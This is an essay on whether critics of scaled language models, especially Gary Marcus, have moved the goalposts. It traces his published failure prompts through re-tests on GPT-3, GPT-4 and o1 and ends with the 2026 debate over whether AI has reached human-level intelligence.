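# Moving goalposts or legitimate refinement? How objections to scaled language models have changed

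## Scaled language models and the sequence of objections to them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Since 2019 the companies that build these models have improved them largely by scaling, which means adding parameters, training data and computation while keeping the method much the same. Critics have argued throughout that the approach lacks something essential to intelligence, but what they say is missing has changed. Early objections were about grammar and understanding, later ones were about reasoning, and the most common in 2026 are about reliability and the amount of data the models need. Some observers accuse the critics of moving the goalposts. The critics reply that they were always talking about general abilities and that opponents misread them as making predictions about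 single examples. Others think tests ought to change as knowledge grows.

### From next-word prediction to agents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model would give that token a higher probability. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Researchers call the model's average prediction error the loss.

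*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues in detail for why so narrow an exercise could produce something general. A network that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of English. Learning which letters are common brings the figure down to about 5 bits, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits sentences start to make sense. After that the gains are tiny. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. People manage about 0.7 bits, and Branwen argues that closing the last few tenths requires predicting everything in a text that depends on causal or common-sense reasoning. Branwen concedes that the argument long felt like a magic trick, because training might have needed more text than exists, or the models might have gone on absorbing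 surface facts forever.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first model in the sequence to attract wide notice. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, more than ten times the parameters and data of its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, but that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI expected more data and computation to improve the results.

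Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested that expectation with GPT-3, which kept nearly the same design but had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. People were surprised that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. It also did well on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. A doubling of model size had recently raised the best score on that test by only 1.5 points, and earlier in 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples and 86% with them, against a previous best of 68%. Part of the test had leaked into the training data, but the effect on the score appears to have been negligible. Many readers were still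 unimpressed. In a follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls that the consensus matched the title of one response, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

OpenAI stopped publishing model sizes when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did give evidence that scaling had become predictable. OpenAI fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to much smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth.

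From late 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train "reasoning models" that work through long intermediate steps before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's first such model, o1, averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning before it answered. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model: first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, then with ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks, and finally with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one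 pass, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). These training methods go beyond text prediction, and the two sides disagree about whose view their success supports.

The leading models of 2026 work as agents that search the web, run programs and correct their own work over many hours. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released K3, the largest open model up to that point. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that it designed a small computer chip, verified in simulation, during a single 48-hour run without human help. Moonshot still ranked it behind the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The company also credits changes in architecture and training with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computation into ability, so size only partly explains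 what the model can do. For a model of the same generation, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, nearly seventy times as many tokens as GPT-3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose comparable figures for several of the top closed systems, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index.

### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

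The strong form of the scaling hypothesis claims that scaling is enough, or nearly enough, to reach human-level ability. The weak form claims only that scale keeps helping. Much of the disagreement between critics and enthusiasts comes from switching between the two claims. Anyone who denied the weak form in 2020 was wrong, because GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of computation, and GPT-4's loss later matched OpenAI's forecast. These results don't count against critics who denied only the strong form.

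Writers define these labels differently. Branwen attributes the "weak scaling hypothesis" to the laboratory DeepMind and defines it as the view that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, after which each piece will scale. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) define the weak version as the claim that loss falls as a power law in computation, and the strong version as the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that the weak version is easy to test, since the curve might flatten, but not very interesting. They find the strong version interesting, but argue that no result could count against it because its proponents do not say in advance which abilities will appear or when.

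Some sudden jumps in ability may come from the scoring, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently. It gets the whole answer right about 33% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 77%. The underlying skill improved steadily, but the score leapt because the test accepts only perfect answers. Critics could therefore have honestly read the early scores as a missing ability, and enthusiasts could have honestly read the later ones as a new ability.

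It seems fair to hold critics to the standard Rushing and Gomez-Lavin apply to enthusiasts. The claim that scale will eventually produce intelligence is hard to refute, and so is the claim that the models do not really understand when nobody says what would count as understanding.

### The usual story of the objections

In the usual story, critics retreat from one position to the next, starting with the linguist Noam Chomsky. He argued against statistical models of grammar in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), long before neural language models, and he and two co-authors renewed a version of the argument against ChatGPT in the *New York Times* in 2023. His objection concerns what cognitive scientists now call formal competence, the command of a language's rules, rather than functional competence, the ability to use language to think and act. Bisk and colleagues can represent the second stage,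 and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who published *larger language models may disappoint you* on the forum LessWrong in 2021, can represent the third. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whose test prompts feature heavily in the charge that critics move the goalposts, pressed the objection about reliability in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The developmental psychologist Michael Frank described the data gap in 2023, more as a puzzle than as a verdict on the models.

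| Objection | Date | Representative critic | The claim in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1957, renewed 2023 | Noam Chomsky | The statistics of word sequences cannot explain what makes a sentence grammatical. |
| Understanding | 2020 | Yonatan Bisk and colleagues | Text alone leaves out the physical and social experience that gives words their meaning. |
| Reasoning | 2021 | nostalgebraist | Larger models will stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities. |
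| Reliability | 2022 | Gary Marcus | Deep learning works best where rough results will do and mistakes cost little. |
| Data efficiency | 2023 | Michael Frank | Models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do. |

The objections appeared in a less orderly sequence than in the table. Chomsky's attack on ChatGPT came three years after Bisk and colleagues had turned to experience and meaning. The supposedly late objections were also raised early, and some of the clearest statements of them come from the developers. Brown and colleagues opened the GPT-3 paper by observing that people can usually pick up a new language task from a few examples or a simple instruction, while systems of the day still largely struggled to do so. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" and did not learn from experience. The numbers behind the data objection were also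 public by then. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, estimates that a young American child hears around 6 million words a year. If each token counts as a word, which somewhat overstates the amount of text, GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 50,000 years of listening and Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than 3 million years.

The critics in the five rows are also different people. If one critic objects to grammar and then stops, and another who never cared about grammar later objects to reasoning, the critics as a group have changed their position although no individual has. Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires following that person's claims over time.

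### Moving the goalposts and the AI effect

Moving the goalposts is an informal fallacy, meaning that the fault lies in how someone argues and not in the argument's logical form. A person sets a standard and an opponent meets it, but the person then rejects the evidence and demands something new, usually harder, without conceding that the opponent met the first standard. The missing concession makes this a fallacy. A critic who grants that the models passed the old test and explains why a different one would be more informative has refined the test.

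The AI effect, a broader and older pattern, is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in *Machines Who Think* as an odd paradox in which other disciplines absorb the successes of AI and AI researchers keep only the problems they have not solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as just computation. Chess is the standard example. People treated it as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which many attributed the victory to brute-force search. Reading printed text and recognising speech also went from being central problems of AI to ordinary engineering.

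Deni Ellis Béchard applied the pattern to language models in late 2025, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. That year GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by text alone, and the result barely made the news. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people change what counts as "real intelligence" to protect human distinctiveness. Hofstadter's own record shows that people may also change it because a test turned out to be poor. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could do little except play chess. The reasonable conclusion in 1997 was that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence and that Hofstadter's prediction had failed. The AI effect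 becomes a way of dodging evidence when people reject the test without admitting that the prediction failed.

### Why the record matters

Critics now say that language models are too unreliable for important work and learn too inefficiently from data to reach human-level ability by being scaled up. Few readers can check these claims themselves, so many judge them by the critics' track record. The claims deserve less trust if the critics made definite predictions that failed. But the failures are weak evidence about the critics' judgement if opponents turned general claims into narrow predictions and refuted only those.

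Read as a forecast about test scores, the remark by Bisk and colleagues about LAMBADA failed within months. It can also be read as a claim that text lacks the experience on which meaning depends, and that claim survives because supplying the last word of a passage hardly tests it. But they had offered the small gain on LAMBADA as a reason for their conclusion, so the claim was weakened when the gain became large.

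nostalgebraist left less room for interpretation. The 2021 essay forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The jump from 12% to 74% on a mathematics exam three years later is hard to square with that. The best defence available is that the forecast was about bigger versions of GPT-3, and that o1 had also had a kind of training GPT-3 never received.

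## The charge that critics keep moving the goalposts

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the charge the form that later accusers have reused, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, published in June 2022. Explaining why he had agreed to bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making certain mistakes, Alexander described a cycle. A company releases a model that does amazing things. Somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that the model fails terribly at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence, which a clever pattern-matcher lacks. Months or years later, a bigger pattern-matcher does the tasks easily. The critic then finds slightly less trivial tasks that defeat the new model and makes the same argument about them.

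Alexander could check the charge against what Marcus had written. Marcus published lists of failed prompts in January and August 2020 and said what he thought the failures meant, so anyone with access to a newer model could run the same prompts again. The case also follows a single critic's claims over time.

### What Marcus asked GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical question. Nativists, who include Marcus and Chomsky, think intelligence develops from innate structure, such as a grammar or ideas of objects and causes. Empiricists, whom Marcus associates with John Locke, think it comes almost entirely from experience. GPT-2 started with no nouns, verbs or sentence structure, only a general-purpose network and its training text. Marcus argued in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020) that this made it about as close to a blank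 slate as anyone was likely to get.

He granted that GPT-2's sentences were almost always grammatical, that it usually kept to the topic, and that it completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". He then gave it the openings of very short stories whose next words depended on what had happened so far. When one more trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each, and it gave English as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Hamburg. Its answers also changed from one run to the next. For a man from Delphi, it gave Greek on one attempt, Latin on another and "Coptic Arabic" on a third.

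GPT-2 could predict that a number should follow the words "the total number is", but finding the right number requires keeping track of objects and events, which Marcus thought was outside its scope. He offered his prompts as evidence that the empiricist approach had failed even with enormous amounts of data and computation, and he called GPT-2 "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". The charge against him depends on that conclusion. If he had only listed one model's defects, a better model would not have counted against him.

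OpenAI described GPT-3 four months later. The company refused research access to Marcus and his co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, so a colleague who had access ran their prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which they published in August 2020, presented six failures, each meant to show a different kind of weakness. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Another prompt asked how to get a dining table through a doorway narrower than the table, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. A third came from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. The intended ending is that Jack will make Janet take the new top back, but GPT-3 wrote that he would get a top. Marcus and Davis remarked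 that the problem was still beyond AI after nearly fifty years.

They concluded that a hundredfold increase in data had helped "only a bit". More data would make the imitation of language more fluent, they wrote, but "it does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

### Alexander's re-tests

Alexander gave the prompts to the most advanced version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered in mid-2022, keeping Marcus's exact wording. For the first list, he also tried a similar example of each problem to check whether OpenAI had added the published ones by hand, and he found no sign that it had.

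He scored nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. The newer model got five clearly right and two clearly wrong, and two were debatable, so he put the total at "between five and seven". One of the debatable answers was that a foot tends to bleed when an anvil lands on it. Of the six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version got four right and earned half a mark on a fifth, about a lawyer whose only clean suit is a bathing suit. Both versions sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit, but only the newer one added that this would normally be inappropriate and suggested excuses to offer the judge.

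| Prompt, in brief | Earlier answer | Answer in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | Five (GPT-2) | Three | Right |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent... | Creole (GPT-2) | Greek | Right |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving... | Six to eight drops of beer (GPT-2) | A third of a litre of water | Wrong |
| Cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | The drinker dies (GPT-3, 2020) | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Right |
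| A table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3, 2020) | Take the legs off the table | Right |
| Jack already has a top | He will get a top (GPT-3, 2020) | He will like a bottom | Wrong |

Alexander thought that some of the remaining errors came from the prompts. GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3 both gave Spanish as the language a person from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluently. But Americans rarely say in English that they are fluent in English, so another language is a plausible guess for a model that imitates ordinary writing. When Alexander asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English. In another prompt, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and the model had to give the keys' location "now". It put them in the person's purse. When a very similar problem was posed as a plain question, the model gave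 the correct location, on the table in the bar.

Marcus and Davis had expected this defence. In 2020 they rewrote the grape-juice story as a multiple-choice question themselves, and the original GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. They complained that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on the answers. But the correct answer fits less well with their stronger claim that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world, because a model with no information about grape juice should not do better when the question is clearer.

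The re-tests are also weaker evidence about the effect of size than Alexander suggested. He described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but it was probably one of the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That training may account for much of the improvement on prompts that read like test questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extra parameters fixed the failures, though Marcus's critics can fairly say that a language model overcame them without the innate structure he thought it needed.

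### GPT-4, o1 and the continuing list

After OpenAI released GPT-4, a LessWrong user gave it all fifteen of Alexander's prompts. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), GPT-4 answered every one correctly, including those about the broken bottle, the keys and Jack's top. The user first asked for completions of at most fifty words but did not otherwise explain the problems.

By then the prompts had been on the internet for up to three years. Readers of the post worried about contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, and one suspected that OpenAI had deliberately included Marcus's examples. Another replied that Marcus's and Alexander's articles reproduced the models' wrong answers, so training on those pages should not have taught GPT-4 the right ones. This point has some force against Marcus and Davis in particular, who had described GPT-3's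 method as "a massive act of cutting and pasting". A system that only pasted together what it had read would have been at least as likely to repeat the mistakes. One reader also reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This was a small test, but together with the point about wrong answers, it suggests that contamination is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Marcus had meanwhile found a new failure. He agreed that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, but wrote that he could not see how anyone would make a system safe if it did not understand the word "third". A LessWrong user tested this. GPT-4 correctly named the third item in a list and the third word of a sentence, but chose the wrong word when asked for the third letter of the third word. Other users attributed the error to language models processing text as tokens rather than letters. In a longer response to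 GPT-4, Marcus said he was more convinced than before that the model was "an off-ramp" on the way to human-level AI, and complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to explain the model's successes or predict its failures.

To Alexander's supporters this looked like the cycle starting again. The GPT-4 post's author asked Marcus for prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb and would mostly still work on GPT-5. A reader argued more generally that if some class of problems is hard for language models and will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark that successive models keep failing. This is probably the most useful idea from the exchange, because a critic who correctly predicted which failures would last would have answered the charge of moving the goalposts.

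Marcus had asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of American states with their population, area and median income, and it had left some states out. He took the errors as support for his view that excitement about human-level AI was "the madness of crowds". In February 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd gave the same request to the reasoning model o1, which listed all fifty states and then correctly added a column for population density. Marcus had also asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Todd asked o1 to count the vowels in the names of the American states, and it appeared to succeed, though he expected that the table still contained some mistakes.

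Todd's example differs from the earlier ones because the better model already existed. In 2020 Marcus tested the newest models he could access, and better ones came later. When Marcus published his complaint in 2025, the better model was already on sale for $20 a month, so his error was to judge the field by an old product. The retellings have also blurred some details. Todd and the GPT-4 post both describe the fifteen prompts as problems that defeated GPT-3, but nine of them come from the list Marcus made for GPT-2.

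### The charge beyond one set of prompts

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* (2022), the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel traces the case against Marcus back to a 2012 *New Yorker* article. Marcus wrote there that deep learning, the general method behind language models, had no way to represent causes and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. He also expected it to have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling". Hoel replies that these predictions all failed. He cites PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters that did well on a broad set of tests, including questions about causes, and Minerva, another Google model, which raised the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 7% to over 50%. In April 2022 Marcus had said that PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2 did not represent progress on the field's deepest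 challenges. By July he was willing to call Minerva "measurable progress on a benchmark".

The 2012 passage is more careful than Hoel makes it sound. Marcus wrote that the systems were "likely to face challenges" with abstract ideas, which leaves open the possibility that they would overcome them. But he meant the passage as guidance about where the method would struggle, and it has turned out to be poor guidance.

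Hoel also argues that the goalposts keep moving because critics who run out of tasks that machines can't do start to demand that machines do the tasks in a human way. He considers this an impossible standard because neuroscience has no overall theory of how people think, so nobody can say when a machine has met it. He adds that a silly answer reveals much less about a model than about a person, who usually gives one considered answer. A model can produce ten in a few seconds, and Hoel thinks one good answer among them is the achievement that matters. This part of the argument is harder to accept. It makes sense for a novelist looking for ideas, but someone asking whether two drinks are safe to mix needs to know which answer is the good one. Marcus had also complained about inconsistent answers in his first article, so he cannot have begun raising reliability only after losing the argument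 about ability.

The broadest version of the charge appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four academics, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, informally define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They do not think any single test can settle the matter. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues propose to judge machines the same way.

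Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next, the expert level, covers gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They argue that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that insisting on the third would ask more of machines than anyone asks of a person.

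For the lowest tier, Chen and colleagues could cite GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test. Other researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took the model for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. A critic who had named the Turing test as the standard would have to concede that a machine has met it, but many critics never named it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus note that much simpler programs had already fooled inexpert judges with conversational tricks, and they in turn accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI.

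The first of the disputed objections that Chen and colleagues answer is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on really new problems. This objection is the most open to the charge of moving the goalposts, because each time a model solves a new problem, the objection's defenders have to say that the problem was not new enough. Chen and colleagues argue that people who respond to every success by predicting the next failure have turned their scepticism from a scientific theory into a dogma.

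They answer the other objections more briefly. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article with a long discussion by philosophers, quotes several of the replies:

- Critics say that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things behave. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
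- To the objection that models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence, they reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases too.
- Models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues compare two chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach a level that the other reached in one. They play equally well.

The chess comparison works only if intelligence means what a system can do once it has learned, but many who raise the objection care about the ability to learn new things quickly. The reply about world models has a similar difficulty because it defines a world model by the answers a system gives. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in the discussion that answers alone can't settle the question, since a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could produce the right answers without any intelligence. Maudlin thinks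 it is reasonable, and not prejudiced against machines, to consider how a system produces its answers. Someone who has always held this view has not moved the goalposts by being unimpressed by a test score, although they should also not have used failed test questions as evidence.

Another philosopher, Daniel Story, found a shift within the *Nature* article. It first defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, but when critics object that some of those tasks involve moving a body, it calls the demand that AGI do them anthropocentric. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting their definition to tasks that need no body, but they would then be changing the standard to keep their conclusion, which is what they accuse the critics of doing.

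### How much the pattern proves

Alexander claimed less than some of the people who quote him. He allowed that Marcus might be right that people have some kind of intelligence which no descendant of GPT will match. But he argued that none of Marcus's examples required it, because later models kept getting them right. In Astral Codex Ten he illustrates this with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching keywords. A critic might complain that when a user types "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, ELIZA greets them as if they had just met. Its makers could fix that in a second version, and the critic could still truthfully say that the new program had nothing like human intelligence, even though the example had been a bad one.

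The re-tests seriously damage the argument Marcus made in 2020. He inferred from a handful of simple failures that it was time to consider other approaches, but within about three years models without the built-in structure he favoured had overcome all fifteen of the failures Alexander collected. Most of any new list of this kind will probably be out of date within a year or two. The exact rate of improvement is less certain, because Alexander re-ran only failures. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes and 70 failures in its 157 original tests. Marcus conceded, in a remark quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but he did not accept that this affected the underlying problem.

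Whether the pattern counts against the critics' conclusion as well as their examples depends partly on whether new failures are becoming harder to find and less elementary. If anyone could still find one in five minutes, and it was as elementary as miscounting three trophies, the repairs would look like patches on a system that lacked some general ability. In Alexander's description of the cycle, though, each new set of tasks is "slightly less trivial" than the last. Marcus's examples loosely fit that description, moving from adding one trophy to two, to picking out letters within words, to filling in a table of fifty states. But he chose them to make a point, and nobody in these exchanges measured how long it took to find a failure or how many attempts succeeded along the way.

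## The reply that the goal never moved

Marcus answered Alexander one day later. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he agreed that newer models had fixed many of the failures he had published, but he denied that this counted for much. He and Davis had meant each prompt in their 2020 article to illustrate one of six classes of problem: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and non sequiturs. The fatal grape juice was a failure of biological reasoning, and the table in the doorway was a failure of physical reasoning. A later model might handle both prompts, but Marcus doubted that anyone would seriously claim it had solved either class. "The overall goalposts have remained the same," he wrote, adding that they were all in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis.

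The distinction itself is sound. A child who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six may still be unable to multiply, and asking for seven eights again won't reveal it. Marcus thought language models were in a similar position because they lacked what he called cognitive models of the world, which others call world models. Larger models had absorbed more patterns of word use, so they made fewer absurd mistakes, but he expected them to remain easy to break. He allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one.

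For a new example, Davis used the phrase "Let's think step by step", which had improved GPT-3's performance on some sets of problems when included in the prompt. He added it to a question about Sally's cow, which had died the day before, and asked when the cow would be alive again. GPT-3's answer on this first attempt was nine months, with the explanation that burying the cow would take a few hours and a new cow would take nine months to be born.

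### What *Rebooting AI* asked of a machine

McLaughlin (2019) summarised the general demand of *Rebooting AI* as common sense, including a grasp of time, space and causality. The book's chapter on language, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), is much more specific. It quotes a few lines from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder, in which a boy, Almanzo, asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a wallet. Thompson slaps his pocket, shouts that he has, and counts the money when Almanzo hands him the wallet. Marcus and Davis wanted a machine to answer questions such as why Thompson slapped his pocket, whether he knew before Almanzo spoke that the wallet was missing, and whether all the money was still there.

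Their other tests were similar. A machine that reads a newspaper item about the hundredth anniversary of Ella Fitzgerald's birth should work out that she was alive in 1960 but not in 1860. When asked for a fast-food restaurant that is not a McDonald's, it should not list three McDonald's, as Apple's Siri had done. It should also know who "she" is in "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer". That sentence comes from a Winograd schema, a pair of nearly identical sentences in which a small change of wording makes the pronoun refer to someone else. Marcus and Davis called these schemas one of the most challenging tests then available.

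The 2020 prompts continue this list. Davis and Marcus included the Almanzo passage among them, along with three variations on it. The book also supports Marcus's claim that he distinguished examples from classes before anyone accused him of moving the goalposts. In August 2018, Google Translate used the French verb for a machine that functions to translate an English sentence about an electrician who "works on Sundays". By March 2019 it got the sentence right. When Marcus and Davis removed the full stop, put the sentence in brackets, or changed the electrician to an engineer, the mistake came back. They predicted that the general problems would continue as long as the basic algorithm stayed the same. Marcus slightly overstated how early the book was when he wrote that it went to press before he and Davis had heard of GPT-2, because they were still editing the draft a month after OpenAI announced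 it.

The book gives Marcus less support on what deep learning could achieve. "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem," he and Davis wrote about reading, and they thought it could not even begin to tackle sentences like the one about Elsie's aunt. Three years later, Davis published another set of failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He left out his trials with Winograd schemas because, he explained, he had been confident GPT-3 would do well on them. One of the hardest tests in the 2019 book had become too easy to be useful to a critic. Marcus did not mention this in his reply to Alexander, published the same month. In June 2022 the newer GPT-3 also continued three of the four wallet stories acceptably by Davis and Marcus's marking, although continuing a story is easier than answering questions about it. The leading models of 2026 easily answer the questions about Almanzo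 and Ella Fitzgerald.

Marcus's later demands are harder. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he responded to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's request for an example of something that even a GPT-10 built without new ideas would do badly. Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a merely bigger model could follow whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, and say when to laugh. The 2019 chapter had described something similar as the machine-reading system "of our dreams", but it had also said that machines first needed to comprehend basic texts reliably, and that even this was fairly distant. So Marcus has kept to the same subject, and he never promised to concede once a machine could follow a children's story. But he did say that deep learning would not get that far, and he has been slow to acknowledge that it has.

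### Re-running only the failures

Marcus also thought that a handful of prompts was a poor basis for any verdict, partly because he had been able to try so few. OpenAI had promised him a priority invitation to use GPT-3 but never sent one. For the image generator DALL-E 2, he and Davis borrowed Aaronson's access and tried only 14 prompts because they did not want to impose. Marcus compared this kind of testing to a game of twenty questions. He could get a good hunch about where a model was weak, but he could not be sure that any particular example would keep failing.

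Chance also affects the answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable next token. At zero it never does, but at 0.7 it sometimes does, so the same prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. Alexander and Davis both gave the grape-juice prompt to the newer GPT-3 in mid-2022. In Alexander's run, the drinker sensibly took a sip to check the taste. Davis's run produced a warning that the drink was "not going to taste great", which he and Marcus marked as flawed.

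Davis used this to make a stronger objection, that Alexander had re-tested only prompts the older models had got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose two models are equally good, each with an even chance of answering any question correctly. The older model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and a tester then gives the newer model only the 50 that the older one got wrong. The newer model would probably get about 25 of them right, which would look like improvement even though the models are equally good.

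| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 questions the older model got wrong | 0 right | 25 right |
| The 50 questions the older model got right | 50 right | 25 right |
| All 100 questions | 50 right | 50 right |

The tester sees only the first row, where the score appears to have risen from 0% to 50%. The second row would show an equally large fall, but nobody reran those questions. The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that every failure is due to luck. If some questions are too hard for both models, the newer one will also fail most of them, and the false improvement will be smaller. Running the older model again on the questions it failed would show how much of the apparent gain was due to luck.

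To check for deterioration, Davis and Marcus ran all 80 of their examples on the newer GPT-3. It succeeded on 40 (50%, up from 45% in 2020), failed 32 and gave flawed answers to 8. Some answers had got worse. The older model correctly answered that seven frogs remain if two of six leave a log and three join, but the newer one answered five. On Alexander's six prompts, Davis and Marcus counted three successes, one flawed answer and two failures, while Alexander had counted four and a half successes. The difference was due partly to chance and partly to stricter marking. Davis and Marcus failed the answer about the lawyer in the bathing suit because it suggested that a court might allow beachwear in hot weather.

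These results seriously weaken Alexander's evidence from the second list. Even without any improvement, a model with an even chance on each prompt would get at least four out of six right about one time in three. But the full re-run doesn't rule out an improvement in GPT-3. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of answers as separate samples puts the true change anywhere between a ten-point fall and a twenty-point rise. Davis and Marcus also acknowledged that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and that its errors were subtler, which a count of passes and failures doesn't capture. In one long story, a woman adopts a dog because a girl called Katie is allergic to it. The newer GPT-3 handled this well until its last sentence, which made Katie and the dog best friends, so the whole answer counted as a failure.

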